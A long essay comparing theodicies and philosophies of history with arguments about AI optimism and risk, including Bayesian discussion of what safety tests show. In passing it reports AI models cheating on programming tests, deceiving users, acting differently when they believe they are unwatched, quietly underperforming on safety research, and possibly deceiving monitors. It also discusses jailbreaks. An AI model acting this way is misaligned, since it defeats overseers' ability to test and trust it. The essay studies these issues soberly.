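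Kant was less careful about driftwood. He marvelled that ocean currents carry wood to Arctic coasts where no trees grow, and although he granted that physical causes explain this, he also saw a foreseeing wisdom in it. He expected that if people upstream learned to use the wood themselves, they would trade it to the Arctic for animal products. He could therefore see nature's care whether the wood kept arriving or trade replaced it. His claim that commerce would lead to peace has the same weakness. European states traded heavily with one another in 1914 and still went to war, but this doesn't refute Kant, because he said only that the spirit of commerce would prevail "sooner or later".

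Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel, who lectured on history in Berlin in the 1820s, was not satisfied with a general trust in providence and set out to show God's plan in world history. In the *Philosophy of History*, he complained that pious people see God's hand when someone in trouble gets unexpected help but think it presumptuous to look for that plan, and he called this a "peddling" view of providence. He argued that reason governs the world, and he described his account of history as a theodicy, which Leibniz had attempted only in abstract terms.

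In Robert Hartman's 1953 translation of the lectures on the philosophy of history, Hegel calls history a "slaughter-bench" on which the happiness of peoples and the virtue of individuals have been sacrificed, and asks what purpose these sacrifices served. He answers that they served people's growing consciousness of freedom. He thought that the peoples of the ancient East knew only that one person, the ruler, is free, that the Greeks and Romans knew that some people are, and that the Germanic peoples learned from Christianity that everyone is.

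Hegel thought that individuals advance history's purpose without knowing it. Caesar fought to protect his own position and safety, and so gave Rome the single ruler that Hegel thought the times required. Hegel compares the process to building a house. Builders use fire to melt the iron and water to drive the saws, and the finished house keeps out both fire and rain. In the same way, people's selfish passions build up the laws that restrain them.

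Kant and Hegel both argue that people pursuing their own ends come into conflict, which causes great suffering but also produces something nobody intended, such as a state or wider freedom. Historians can check this case by case, and they will find that conflict sometimes produces laws and sometimes only destruction. Kant and Hegel also claim that the good result was inevitable, and Hegel adds that it reconciles us to the suffering.

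Hegel presents the claim that reason rules history as a conclusion from history itself, but he also says that philosophy has already proved it and that the world looks rational to anyone who looks at it rationally. It is hard to see what event could have counted against this claim. He has little to offer the people on history's slaughter-bench. Even his great men, once they have achieved their aims, "fall off like empty hulls from the kernel". Ivan Karamazov's complaint about the tortured child applies to Hegel's view at least as strongly as it does to Christianity, because a Christian can hope that the child will share in the final happiness.

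### Löwith and Blumenberg on the origin of progress

The German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that such theories are Christian expectation in secular form. In *Meaning in History* (1949) he described modern views of history as Christian in origin and anti-Christian in result. *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*, his short paper summarising the book, places the change from Christian to secular history between two works. In 1681 the French bishop Bossuet published a history of the world, up to Charlemagne, as guided by God's providence. Voltaire's history of 1756 began where Bossuet had stopped and replaced God's will with human will and reason. Löwith thinks Voltaire and his successors nevertheless kept the Christian expectation of a future fulfilment that gives meaning to everything before it.

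Löwith argues that nobody comes to believe history has a built-in direction just by looking at events. Greek historians studied wars and empires closely without forming that belief. Polybius explained how Rome came to dominate the world, but he believed that constitutions rise and decay in a cycle, and he admired the Roman general Scipio for reflecting, as Carthage fell, that Rome would fall too. Jews and Christians, by contrast, looked forward to judgement and salvation. Löwith concludes that modern people who hope for progress towards a better world "are still Jews and Christians", whether or not they think of themselves that way. Yudkowsky has similarly remarked that Marx believed in a divine plan without believing in God.

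Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, replied in 1966 with *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age*. He pointed out that in Christian teaching God breaks into history from outside and ends it, while people who believe in progress expect something they already see happening to continue. The idea of progress is also hopeful, but by the time it appeared, Christians thought of the end of the world with more dread than hope, and fear of the Last Judgement was unlikely to motivate people to improve life on earth.

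Blumenberg traces the idea to more ordinary experiences. Astronomers found that their results grew more accurate as observations accumulated over long periods, so a science could advance beyond what any single generation achieved. Seventeenth-century writers argued about whether modern literature could equal that of the ancients. People generalised from cases like these. Blumenberg argues that the idea of endless progress also began partly as resignation. Descartes had seriously hoped to complete physics, medicine and ethics within his own lifetime, and when such hopes failed, people expected the work to take longer.

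This modest idea does not explain why later philosophers thought progress was inevitable and covered the whole of history. Blumenberg calls his explanation "reoccupation". Christianity had taught Europeans to ask what world history means from beginning to end. When many stopped accepting the Christian answer, they kept asking the question and stretched the idea of progress until it seemed to answer it. Löwith thinks modern people inherited the expectation itself, whereas Blumenberg thinks they inherited only the question and would have done better to leave it open.

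Deciding between Löwith and Blumenberg takes more evidence than a resemblance between belief in progress and Christian teaching about the end of the world. Blumenberg takes his standard of proof from the legal sense of "secularisation", the seizure of church property. Someone who alleges a seizure should be able to identify the property and show that the church owned it first and that somebody else took it. To meet that standard, Löwith's thesis needs early writers on progress who demonstrably adapted the Christian teaching. Blumenberg's account gains support if the earliest talk of progress concerned particular fields, such as astronomy, and the claims about all of history came later. It would also count against Löwith's thesis if thinkers in a culture with cumulative science and no biblical tradition came to believe in universal progress on their own.

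Voltaire's debt to Bossuet is good evidence of contact, but it fits both Löwith's account and Blumenberg's, because a writer refuting a book may take over its plot or only its question. Scholars still disagree. Torbidoni (2020), in *Una reevaluación del debate Löwith-Blumenberg en torno al surgimiento de la modernidad*, suggests that Blumenberg shows what brought about the idea of progress, while Löwith shows why people came to think progress had a goal. Detlaf, in *Karl Löwith’s secularization thesis in the light of Hans Blumenberg’s critique*, defends Löwith against the charge that he treats ideas as unchanging substances that pass from one age to the next.

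Torbidoni's division of labour seems sensible, but Blumenberg's distinction between possible and inevitable progress is more useful for judging claims about AI. Someone can think that AI may well cure many diseases without thinking that such progress is inevitable.

### Teilhard and the accelerationists

The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan applies this debate to AI in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*. He begins with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest who served as a stretcher-bearer in the First World War. Teilhard came to believe that the history of the cosmos is an unstoppable rise towards more complex forms of intelligence. He thought people were building a kind of planetary brain, whether they meant to or not, by linking the earth with ever faster flows of information. He regarded even the war as a growth spurt in this process.

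Teilhard also thought that intelligence could survive the death of the sun if it left human flesh behind in time. He wrote that its triumph would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind", and he compared the being that would replace us to a tumour that grows out of humanity and pushes it aside. This makes humanity itself a means to the triumph of intelligence, whereas Hegel had treated individuals and peoples as means to the freedom of humanity.

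Moynihan finds the same pattern in effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement for developing AI and other technology as fast as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the movement's public launch to a May 2022 post by the pseudonymous Beff Jezos, whom journalists later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out the movement's theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022).

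One manifesto of the effective accelerationist (e/acc) movement starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter driven by outside energy rearranges itself. It claims that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy (energy available to do work) and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder). On this view, living things do this well and intelligent ones do it better. The manifesto treats capitalism as a further form of intelligence, because competition moves resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. The movement therefore aims to follow the "will of the universe", which the manifesto describes as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". The movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so the minds that spread to the stars need not be human. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes another e/acc manifesto as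 stating that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped".

Even if the physics were right, it would not show that the outcome is good for us. A forest fire, for example, turns free energy into entropy very efficiently. Jezos and bayeslord also cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their summary, a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. But fitness here means success at reproducing, and Darwin's parasitic wasps reproduce very successfully. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat your mother's cancer because the will of the universe is for her nutrients to feed younger organisms.

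The notes contain a better argument, which does not assume that the universe has a will. Regulators use simple models of an economy too complicated to predict, and they get poor information, so central control often fails where competition and experiment would succeed. People can check this against the record of particular regulations. But the argument, like Altman's confidence that society will learn from its mistakes, applies only where people can recover from a failure.

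By 2026 the movement had lost much of its energy. *the slow death of the accelerationist* (2026) says it is mostly dead because AI has become ordinary and people now associate AI with threats to their jobs. A commenter on the post suggests that e/acc may instead have faded because its members got the lightly regulated industry they wanted. Verdon was still defending e/acc that year, in a debate with Vitalik Buterin, who represented a rival view called d/acc.

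The same commenter noticed a gap in the theory. Accelerationists describe unrestrained markets as evolution in action and regulators as unnatural. But if everything is part of nature, then nature produced the regulators too, and accelerationists need to explain why. The commenter does not mention theology, but Christians face much the same question when they ask how evil got into a world that a good God made.

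Some people who don't use the e/acc label also believe that history has a fixed direction. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, has published an essay called *The future of AI is already written*. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago compares this outlook to Calvinism, whose followers believed that God had decided in advance who would be saved. He argues that developers can still choose which technologies to advance first. *Water Above the Ocean* largely agrees that technology shapes society, as when rice farming creates a need for irrigation and for people to control it. But it objects that Mechanize argues at length that technology determines how societies turn out, while giving only a paragraph and a half, with no evidence, to the claim that the automated world will be very good.

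That second claim needs the most support, because people who are sure of it can use it to excuse a great deal. Blumenberg warned that if history had a final goal, those who thought they knew it would feel entitled to use everyone else as a mere means. He preferred the idea of endless progress partly because it gives nobody that excuse.

### What a religious ancestry proves

Moynihan finds inherited religious ideas among advocates of AI safety too. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham imagined a God whose power had no limits that humans could understand. They distinguished everything God could do from what he does within the order he established, and Moynihan compares this to the modern distinction between unaligned and aligned superintelligence. Some safety advocates also hope that an aligned AI will answer every important question and end human disagreement, much as Christians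 once looked forward to a thousand years of peace. Their wish to fill the universe with conscious minds resembles an old belief that the fullest creation is the best one.

By Blumenberg's standard, these similarities do not show that one idea came from another. Anyone who thinks about a being much more powerful than humanity will ask whether its power has limits and whether it is kind, even without having read Ockham. Moynihan does not use the comparison to dismiss AI risk, which he considers very real.

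*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) sets out six stages of an end-of-the-world story: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when human survival is at stake, a rescue and a paradise. Warnings about superintelligence seem to follow the same stages, and Thelot infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

This is an example of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief true or false by where it came from. As a secular version of the rescue, Thelot mentions scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Astronomers who found a real asteroid heading for the earth would also have to describe a danger, a warning and a possible rescue, and we would judge them by their measurements. Something similar happened in cosmology. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe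 had expanded from a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis, but most of the doubters gave way after radio astronomers reported in 1965 that they had detected radiation left over from the hot early universe.

Where a belief comes from can still affect how much weight we give to the fact that people hold it. Suppose, to invent a figure, that 80 per cent of people raised in a Christian culture would expect some great final transformation whether or not one was coming. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8 divided by 0.8, which is 1, so their expectation should neither raise nor lower anyone's odds that one is coming, and we have to look for other evidence.

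Thelot also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than two hundred predicted dates for the end of the world. This is a better argument because it concerns a record of failure. But most of the predictions come from religious traditions, so the list mainly discredits religious ways of predicting the date. And like the record of disasters that society has survived, the list could never include a correct prediction of extinction.

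*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent debates about the future of AI are philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change more than objective disagreements about the technology. This is a fair description of much of what people say about the distant future, including the accelerationists' case. Without their faith in the process, that case consists of speculative physics and a reasonable point about regulators. The description fits the safety debate less well, because researchers can test whether a particular AI system deceives its users or breaks out of its test environment, and the results don't depend on anyone's religious upbringing.

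### Apocalypse and extinction

Moynihan also distinguishes apocalypse from extinction, which Thelot's comparison does not. An apocalypse completes a moral order, because God judges the wicked and the world finally makes sense. Extinction ends that order by removing the only creatures who cared about right and wrong, and the universe carries on with no tendency of its own to bring about what they valued. As Moynihan puts it, "extinction heralds only the ending of sense". He regards extinction as a distinctly modern idea, which people could form only after they stopped assuming that the universe shared their values.

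Yudkowsky's fears fit Thelot's six stages badly. Thelot describes the cataclysm in both kinds of story as inevitable and necessary for paradise. Yudkowsky thinks the catastrophe would leave nobody to enter a paradise, and he wants governments to prevent it. The stages better fit optimists who present a period of upheaval as necessary for abundance.

If machines replaced humanity and spread to other stars, Teilhard might have seen the fulfilment of history, and some accelerationists would too. Most safety advocates would see the end of nearly everything that matters. The two sides could agree on every physical fact and still disagree about whether the machines had carried on anything worth having, so they could not settle the dispute by appealing to thermodynamics.

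Fear of extinction may still carry some religious expectation. Moynihan's example is the atheist Bertrand Russell, who wrote with great feeling about the eventual death of the universe as if it cancelled all human effort. In Moynihan's view, people can feel cheated of an eternal future only if part of them still thinks they deserved one. He admits he may have made a similar mistake at the end of his 2020 book on the history of the idea of human extinction, where he wrote about an ultimate triumph of mind over nature.

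He also sees a possible distortion in the hope that an aligned AI will bring history to a perfect final state, which people should then lock in without delay. He would prefer to make the world "survivable rather than solved", because people correct their values over time, and an AI that permanently fixed one generation's values would prevent later generations from correcting them.

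## Telling a forecast about AI from a theodicy

A forecast about AI can resemble a religious story and still be right. Whether someone is making a forecast or defending a faith depends on how they treat evidence, and four questions help to tell:

1. Had they settled on the conclusion before they looked at the evidence?
2. Do they reinterpret every harm as a benefit?
3. What observation would make them less confident?
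4. Can they name a mechanism that would bring about the good outcome?

Earlier examples show why these questions matter, though neither the theologians nor the AI researchers posed them. Leibniz could conclude that this is the best possible world without examining it, and Pangloss found a benefit in syphilis. Hegel named no event that would have counted against his claim that reason rules history, and the accelerationists do not explain how more entropy would improve anyone's life.

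A bad answer to an objection does not prove the conclusion false. Leibniz thought he could prove God's existence without first explaining evil. If his proofs had worked, he would have been entitled to believe that every evil has a justification, even if he could not say what it was. Optimists about AI have no such proof, so they depend on the evidence about AI itself.

An optimist about AI needs to name evidence that would change her mind and that people could notice in time to act on. AI killing everyone doesn't qualify, because nobody would be left to observe it. Any mechanism she cites for a good outcome also has to work. Kant expected trade to bring peace, but it did not prevent war in 1914.

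### Whether AI is unguided in the way nature is

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk that AI will cause human extinction at about 1 per cent, which they call "a tail risk worth considering". Byrnes (2023) quotes the essay at length in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* and disagrees with much of it.

Belrose and Pope's argument is the most important objection to comparing AI with nature, though they do not discuss theodicies. Developers choose an AI system's design, its training data and the way they score its answers, whereas nobody chose the habits of the parasitic wasps that troubled Darwin. Developers also test the system before deciding whether to sell it, and they can read and alter every number inside it. Belrose and Pope point out that parents cannot do this to a child's brain and have to rely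 on rewards, punishments and role models, yet most children grow up reasonably decent. Developers have far better tools, so they ought to have more control over an AI system than parents have over a child.

Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that in September 2023 Pope won a $50,000 first prize from the funder Open Philanthropy for an essay about the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI system suddenly becomes capable in many new areas while its values diverge from ours. People who fear this often cite human evolution, which produced a spacefaring species very quickly by geological standards. Pope thinks evolution is a poor guide to what happens when engineers train a machine. Sam Marks, a more worried researcher who commented on Byrnes's post, agrees that evolution is misleading about many aspects of the alignment problem.

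The usual reply is that developers control the training but do not directly choose the goals that result from it. Marks gives the example of human raters who press a thumbs-up button whenever an answer pleases them. The rater's happiness and the button press always occur together during training, so Marks sees no obvious reason why the system should come to value the happiness rather than the button press. He also worries that a system trained to look good to its raters may learn to slip in subtle errors that they will miss. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* argues that an AI can learn what people value without adopting those values.

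Michael Wade's flour beetles illustrate the reply well, although none of these writers uses them for this purpose. Wade selected the smallest groups for breeding, but this did not determine whether their descendants' numbers would stay low because of cannibalism, slower development or fewer eggs.

Belrose and Pope consider the worst case, a system that secretly plans to kill its makers. They expect gradient descent, the usual training procedure, to dismantle the circuits needed for the plot and reuse them for something that improves the score. Byrnes objects that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it and without her brain erasing it. Belrose replies that developers can do things to an AI that nobody can do to a person, such as cutting its reasoning short, making it explain itself in words or restoring an earlier version. Byrnes has in mind future systems that learn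 more like brains do. For systems trained like today's language models, he finds many of Belrose and Pope's optimistic claims plausible, but also some pessimistic accounts.

Belrose and Pope are right that people guide AI development much more closely than anything guided evolution, which makes animal suffering poor evidence about how AI will turn out. But a closely guided process can still have surprising results. Amodei, whose company trains AI models, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that training is more like "growing" something than "building" it.

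### Optimists who argue from evidence

Belrose and Pope mostly behave like forecasters. They reach their conclusion by comparing the tools for controlling AI with those for controlling people, and they allow some chance of disaster. They also propose a mechanism, in which each generation of controllable AI systems can help people control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who commented on Byrnes's post, found a gap in this mechanism. A new system that doesn't share people's aims may do useful work only because they monitor it closely, and it might turn on them once the work is too difficult for anyone to check.

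Belrose and Pope come close to turning a harm into a benefit when they discuss jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a system to do something its developer has forbidden. Some people cite jailbreaks as evidence that AI is hard to control. Belrose and Pope answer that jailbreaks "are themselves an AI control method". A defender explained in the comments that a human carries out the jailbreak, so a human is still in control. But as Marks points out, the developer wanted a system that would refuse forbidden requests no matter what anyone typed, and failed to make one.

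Byrnes also argues that an easy technical solution would not be enough, because some people would not use it. They might build an AI with strong aims of its own because they wanted to win a war, make a fortune or see what would happen, or because they thought it wrong to keep AI subservient. Belrose and Pope's figure of 1 per cent therefore seems too low for the evidence they give, but people can dispute it by examining how training works and how developers behave.

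The best recent case that alignment is tractable is *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026 by Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. He writes that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He has been optimistic for years, so a reader might suspect that he had made up his mind in advance, but he describes how things could have gone wrong. Developers had come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and the training strengthens those that earn a reward. One fear was that this would teach systems to pursue their own aims and deceive people in the process. Leike reports that early systems trained heavily in this way showed worrying signs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 were often deceptive.

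Leike does not claim that the cheating was good for anyone. His optimism can also be tested, because he would have to become less confident if more reinforcement learning made each new generation of models more deceptive than the last. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes the mechanism he relies on. Companies have released a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the one before, so researchers can improve their safeguards at every step instead of having to get everything right the first time. Yudkowsky still fears that there is not enough time. Leike's mechanism depends on steps that stay small and mistakes that stay recoverable, and progress over the past few years cannot guarantee either.

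The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* also bases its optimism on evidence, but relies less on how AI systems work internally. It separates the invention of AI products from their adoption by particular people or firms and from their diffusion through society. It argues that diffusion is slow where safety matters most, which would give institutions time to adapt. Researchers can test this by measuring how quickly hospitals, courts and insurers hand over decisions to AI, and the argument would be much weaker if they did so rapidly. The essay also prescribes how people should treat AI, and that prescription needs an argument about values and risks as well as evidence about the speed of diffusion.

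### Amodei's essays on hope and danger

Amodei has published a long essay about the benefits of AI and another about its dangers. His essays are a good example of how the same person can make a forecast in one passage and express something closer to faith in another.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei imagines AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and run as millions of copies. He expects some of the greatest benefits in biology and explains how they would come about. He estimates that a few discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold.

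Amodei supports this estimate by pointing out that the same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck, and that many of the discoveries could have come much earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune mechanism behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could edit genes in general. He also lists obstacles, such as the time cells take to grow and the length of clinical trials. Biologists can dispute any of this. If AI of the kind he describes arrived and the rate of major discoveries barely changed, he would have been wrong.

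Amodei is much less hopeful about politics. He sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy and peace, because it can help both good and bad people and will probably improve propaganda and surveillance. He recalls that people at the start of the twentieth century believed war had ended for good, and that American policymakers later expected trade to make China more liberal. Someone defending a faith in progress would be unlikely to list these failed expectations.

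The essay ends differently, with Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, in which a man from a free and kindly society defeats the emperor of a cruel one at the game that determines who rules the empire. Amodei thinks the kindly society's values are a winning strategy in reality too, and refers to the "arc of the moral universe". He writes that humanity was already heading towards democracy and Enlightenment values, if not inevitably, then "at least as a statistical tendency". He suggests this happens because ideas about fairness and cooperation are hard to argue against and build on one another. But a novel is weak evidence, and he does not say what would count against the tendency. The claim also fits awkwardly with his earlier remark that the trend towards democracy is very loose.

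The venture capitalist Albert Wenger thinks a longing to submit to gods underlies the essay, despite its numbers and footnotes. He points to its title, which comes from a poem, and reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI, named Jesus Christ when he asked whom it most associated with the words "loving grace". He also notes that benevolent machines rule the society in Banks's novels, and warns against handing responsibility to gods that people may be unable to get rid of.

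The exchange with Claude shows very little, because a phrase can have religious associations without affecting the argument about CRISPR. Wenger has a stronger case when he says that Amodei wants to believe in a moral determinism that leads to a better future, though he admits that Amodei doesn't go so far as to call it inevitable. This criticism fits the last few paragraphs of Amodei's essay much better than the rest. Amodei says that a good outcome will take a huge effort, and he complains about AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation.

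Amodei's essay on danger, *The Adolescence of Technology*, appeared on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei rejects both the view that an AI trained to obey could never become dangerous and the view that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power. He would start with limited regulation and strengthen it if the evidence of danger grew. He adds that an honest search for such evidence must allow for finding no danger.

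Amodei also sets a target that people can check. He says it is feasible in 2026 to train Claude so that it almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution, the document of values and principles Anthropic uses in training. This is a better commitment than most optimists make, though "almost never" and "spirit" leave Anthropic a lot of room to judge its own success.

One claim in the essay resembles the belief that history has a fixed direction. Amodei thinks powerful AI was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor, and that the idea of stopping it or even substantially slowing it is untenable. His main reasons are that rivals would carry on and that nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a ban. An effective treaty would prove him wrong, but governments that believe him are less likely to negotiate one. The belief is also convenient for a company building the technology.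 Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable self-fulfilling, and the belief that AI is unstoppable could be too.

### The evil-god challenge and AI pessimism

Pessimists can also protect a conclusion from evidence, and a debate in the philosophy of religion shows how. In *The evil-god challenge*, Law (2010) asks us to imagine a god who is all-powerful and all-knowing but completely evil. Most people dismiss the idea at once, because the world contains far too much good for such a being to have made it. Law calls this the problem of good, the mirror image of the problem of evil.

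A defender of the evil god can reply by reversing the usual theodicies. Perhaps he gives people free will because he wants them to choose cruelty. Perhaps he gives us health and youth so that we will suffer more when we lose them, and children to love so that we will always worry about them. These explanations sound absurd, but they have much the same structure as the familiar ones. Law challenges theists who think the good in the world is enough to rule out the evil god to say why belief in a good god is significantly more reasonable.

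Perry Hendricks replies in *Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge* (2018) that the problem of good fails, and that Law therefore has not shown that belief in an evil god is unreasonable. If, as skeptical theists hold, a good God's reasons for permitting evil would probably escape us, an evil god's reasons for permitting good probably would too. This answers Law's argument, but a theist who rejects the evil god then needs a reason other than the amount of good in the world.

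Some pessimism about AI is structured like the defence of an evil god that Law describes. Suppose someone believes that AI systems behave well only until they are powerful. When a system deceives its testers, she counts this as a warning, and when it is honest and helpful, she says it is waiting until it is powerful. She explains away the system's good behavior just as the evil god's defender explains away a happy childhood.

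There is direct evidence that AI systems may behave differently when someone is testing them. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested during some of Anthropic's pre-release checks. In another experiment, researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, and it became more misaligned. If it had behaved equally well, pessimists would have had a reason to worry less. Nobody has comparable evidence about an evil god's motives for permitting happiness.

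Pessimists name a mechanism too. As Amodei describes the argument, developers train a system to achieve many different goals. Because gaining power helps with most of them, the system learns to seek power in general, and then does so in the real world. He objects that the argument assumes a mind focused on a single narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from the human writing they are trained on. A prediction of the simple version of the argument therefore seems to have failed, and people who relied on that version should lower their confidence.

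Amodei replaces the claim that every AI will seek power with a more moderate worry. A capable system might become dangerous for many reasons, including paranoia, a strange moral theory, or the conclusion that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else. He thinks we can see that the combination of intelligence, independence and poor control is risky without knowing which of these will happen. This worry can come true in more ways, which makes it more plausible but also harder to refute. A pessimist who holds it should be especially clear about what would reassure her.

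In 2008, Yudkowsky's answer to what would lower his estimate of the danger from AI was a mathematical proof of safety. But for someone who accepts nothing less, almost all evidence from actual AI systems is irrelevant. It would be more useful to state how much one's estimate would fall if systems kept behaving well when they believed nobody was watching, and if researchers who looked inside them found no hidden aims.

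### What good behaviour in tests is worth

How much a successful test should reassure us depends on how likely each side thought it was. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new AI system has a 0.9 probability of behaving well in a test if the optimists are right, and a 0.6 probability if the pessimists are right. The likelihood ratios are as follows:

| Result | Probability if optimists are right | Probability if pessimists are right | What the result supports |
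|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour | 0.9 | 0.6 | Optimism, by 1.5 to 1 |
| Bad behaviour | 0.1 | 0.4 | Pessimism, by 4 to 1 |

By Bayes' rule, someone who starts with even odds on optimism should raise its probability to 60 per cent if the system behaves well and lower it to 20 per cent if it behaves badly. Bad behaviour changes her estimate more because both sides expected the system to behave well more often than not.

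Now suppose the pessimists say that a dangerous system would hide its aims, and they too give good behaviour a probability of 0.9. The ratio is then 0.9 divided by 0.9, which is 1, so good behaviour is not evidence for either view. But the probability of bad behaviour is now 0.1 on both views, so that ratio is also 1. Pessimists who dismiss good behaviour in a test because a dangerous system would pass it as often as a safe one therefore cannot cite bad behaviour in the same test as evidence for their view.

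With the original figures, the person who began with even odds gave good behaviour a probability of 0.75, halfway between 0.9 and 0.6. Her average opinion after the test is therefore (0.75 × 60) + (0.25 × 20), or 50 per cent, the same as before the test, as it would be for any test. If one result would make her more pessimistic, the other must make her less so. A pessimist who becomes more worried whatever the result has therefore made a mistake, as has an optimist who becomes more hopeful whatever the result.

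Passing many tests is stronger evidence than passing one, but only if the tests are reasonably independent. If each success favours optimism by 1.5 to 1, five independent successes favour it by about 7.6 to 1. But if the system can recognise all five as tests, the fifth success adds little to the first. Developers learn more from a test that a deceptive system would probably fail.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been more aligned by several measures, including compliance with their developers' specifications. This is what we would expect if Leike's optimism is right, and it counts against the prediction that models would become steadily less obedient as they became more capable. But the article also calls the improvement too small given the higher stakes of more capable systems.

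OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that the company's tests had missed. In response, OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks and devised new tests. Optimists can rightly say that the company found the problem and responded, as Leike's step-by-step mechanism requires, and pessimists can rightly say that the earlier tests gave false reassurance. The discovery makes it more believable that a flawed system would pass such tests, so in the example above we should move the pessimists' 0.6 closer to 0.9, which makes good results from those tests weaker evidence.

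In November, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. This is a problem for using AI to make later AI safe, which Belrose and Pope's mechanism depends on. The report does not show that the model wanted to harm anyone. It is evidence that people cannot yet rely on these systems to help supervise their successors, but much weaker evidence that AI will cause human extinction.

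### Why past survival is weak evidence

Amodei ends his essay on the dangers of AI with an argument from history. He believes people can win because, when things look worst, they tend to find the courage and wisdom they need "seemingly at the last minute". People have survived plagues, world wars and the invention of nuclear weapons, so it is natural to hope they will survive AI too.

Any species that can look back on its history will find that it has survived every crisis so far. Amodei imagines thousands of planets where a species faces industrialisation, nuclear weapons and finally thinking machines. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 such planets and that each crisis destroys half of the species that reach it. After three crises, 125 species are left, all with a perfect record of survival. Somebody on each planet could write that their species always pulls through at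 the last minute, but the fourth crisis will still destroy about half of the 125.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this kind of effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. They argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of catastrophes, because the worst ones leave no observers to record them.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the historical record is not biased in the way they claim. An older story by the philosopher John Leslie helps explain why someone might agree with Thomas. A prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, and every shot misses. She could not have observed her own death, but her survival is still very good evidence that the marksmen meant to miss.

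Suppose, in the planets example, that half of the 1,000 species are careful, with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each crisis, and half are reckless, with a 50 per cent chance. After three crises, about 365 careful species and 62 reckless ones remain. A member of a surviving species who knew only this could reasonably be about 85 per cent confident that her species was careful. Its survival is evidence of care because careful species were more likely to survive.

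This seems right, and it means that optimists may count humanity's survival of earlier crises as evidence for their view. But that survival is evidence about AI only if whatever got people through those crises will also help with this one. The restraint of a few governments may have prevented nuclear war, but nuclear weapons have no aims and do not behave better when inspected, as an AI system might. The record also includes narrow escapes, which suggests that people survived partly through luck as well as care.

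## Optimism and hope without a guarantee

People who stop believing that God or history guarantees a good outcome may still think the world is good, feel glad to be alive and hope for the future. Some Christian philosophers doubt that they can do so consistently. Loke's *Yujin Nagasawa, The Problem of Evil for Atheists* (2025) quotes J. P. Moreland and William Lane Craig, who wrote in 2003 that if God does not exist "we are locked without hope" in a world of unredeemed suffering. Yujin Nagasawa turned this complaint into a detailed argument in his 2018 essay *The Problem of Evil for Atheists*.

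### Suffering as part of the system

Most arguments from evil cite particular events, such as the Holocaust, or kinds of event, such as earthquakes. Nagasawa, a theist, instead objects to the biological system that produced us. Under natural selection, animals compete to survive. The weaker ones die, and the survivors die later, often painfully. He calls this systemic evil because the suffering comes from the system's normal operation.

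Nagasawa describes existential optimism as the view that the world is good on the whole and that we should be thankful to exist. Many atheists seem to hold this view. The biologist Richard Dawkins has called natural selection "a very unpleasant process" and said he does not want to live in that kind of world. But he has also said that "we have cause to give thanks for our highly improbable existence", and for the evolutionary processes behind it. Nagasawa thinks these two attitudes conflict. He compares this gratitude to smiling while standing on the corpses of the people and animals whose deaths allowed us to live.

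The philosopher Janna Thompson described a similar puzzle. Suppose a woman's grandparents met only because of the Holocaust. She is glad to exist, but she also wishes the Holocaust had never happened, and without it she would not exist. Thompson argues that she can consistently wish she had come to exist in some other way. Nagasawa doubts that this works for natural selection, because we would have to wish for different laws of nature. We might, for example, wish that a higher intelligence had made us out of silicon. He thinks anyone who wants that is no longer grateful for this world. That doesn't seem to follow, since someone can be grateful for their childhood on a poor farm and still wish that nobody had to live that way.

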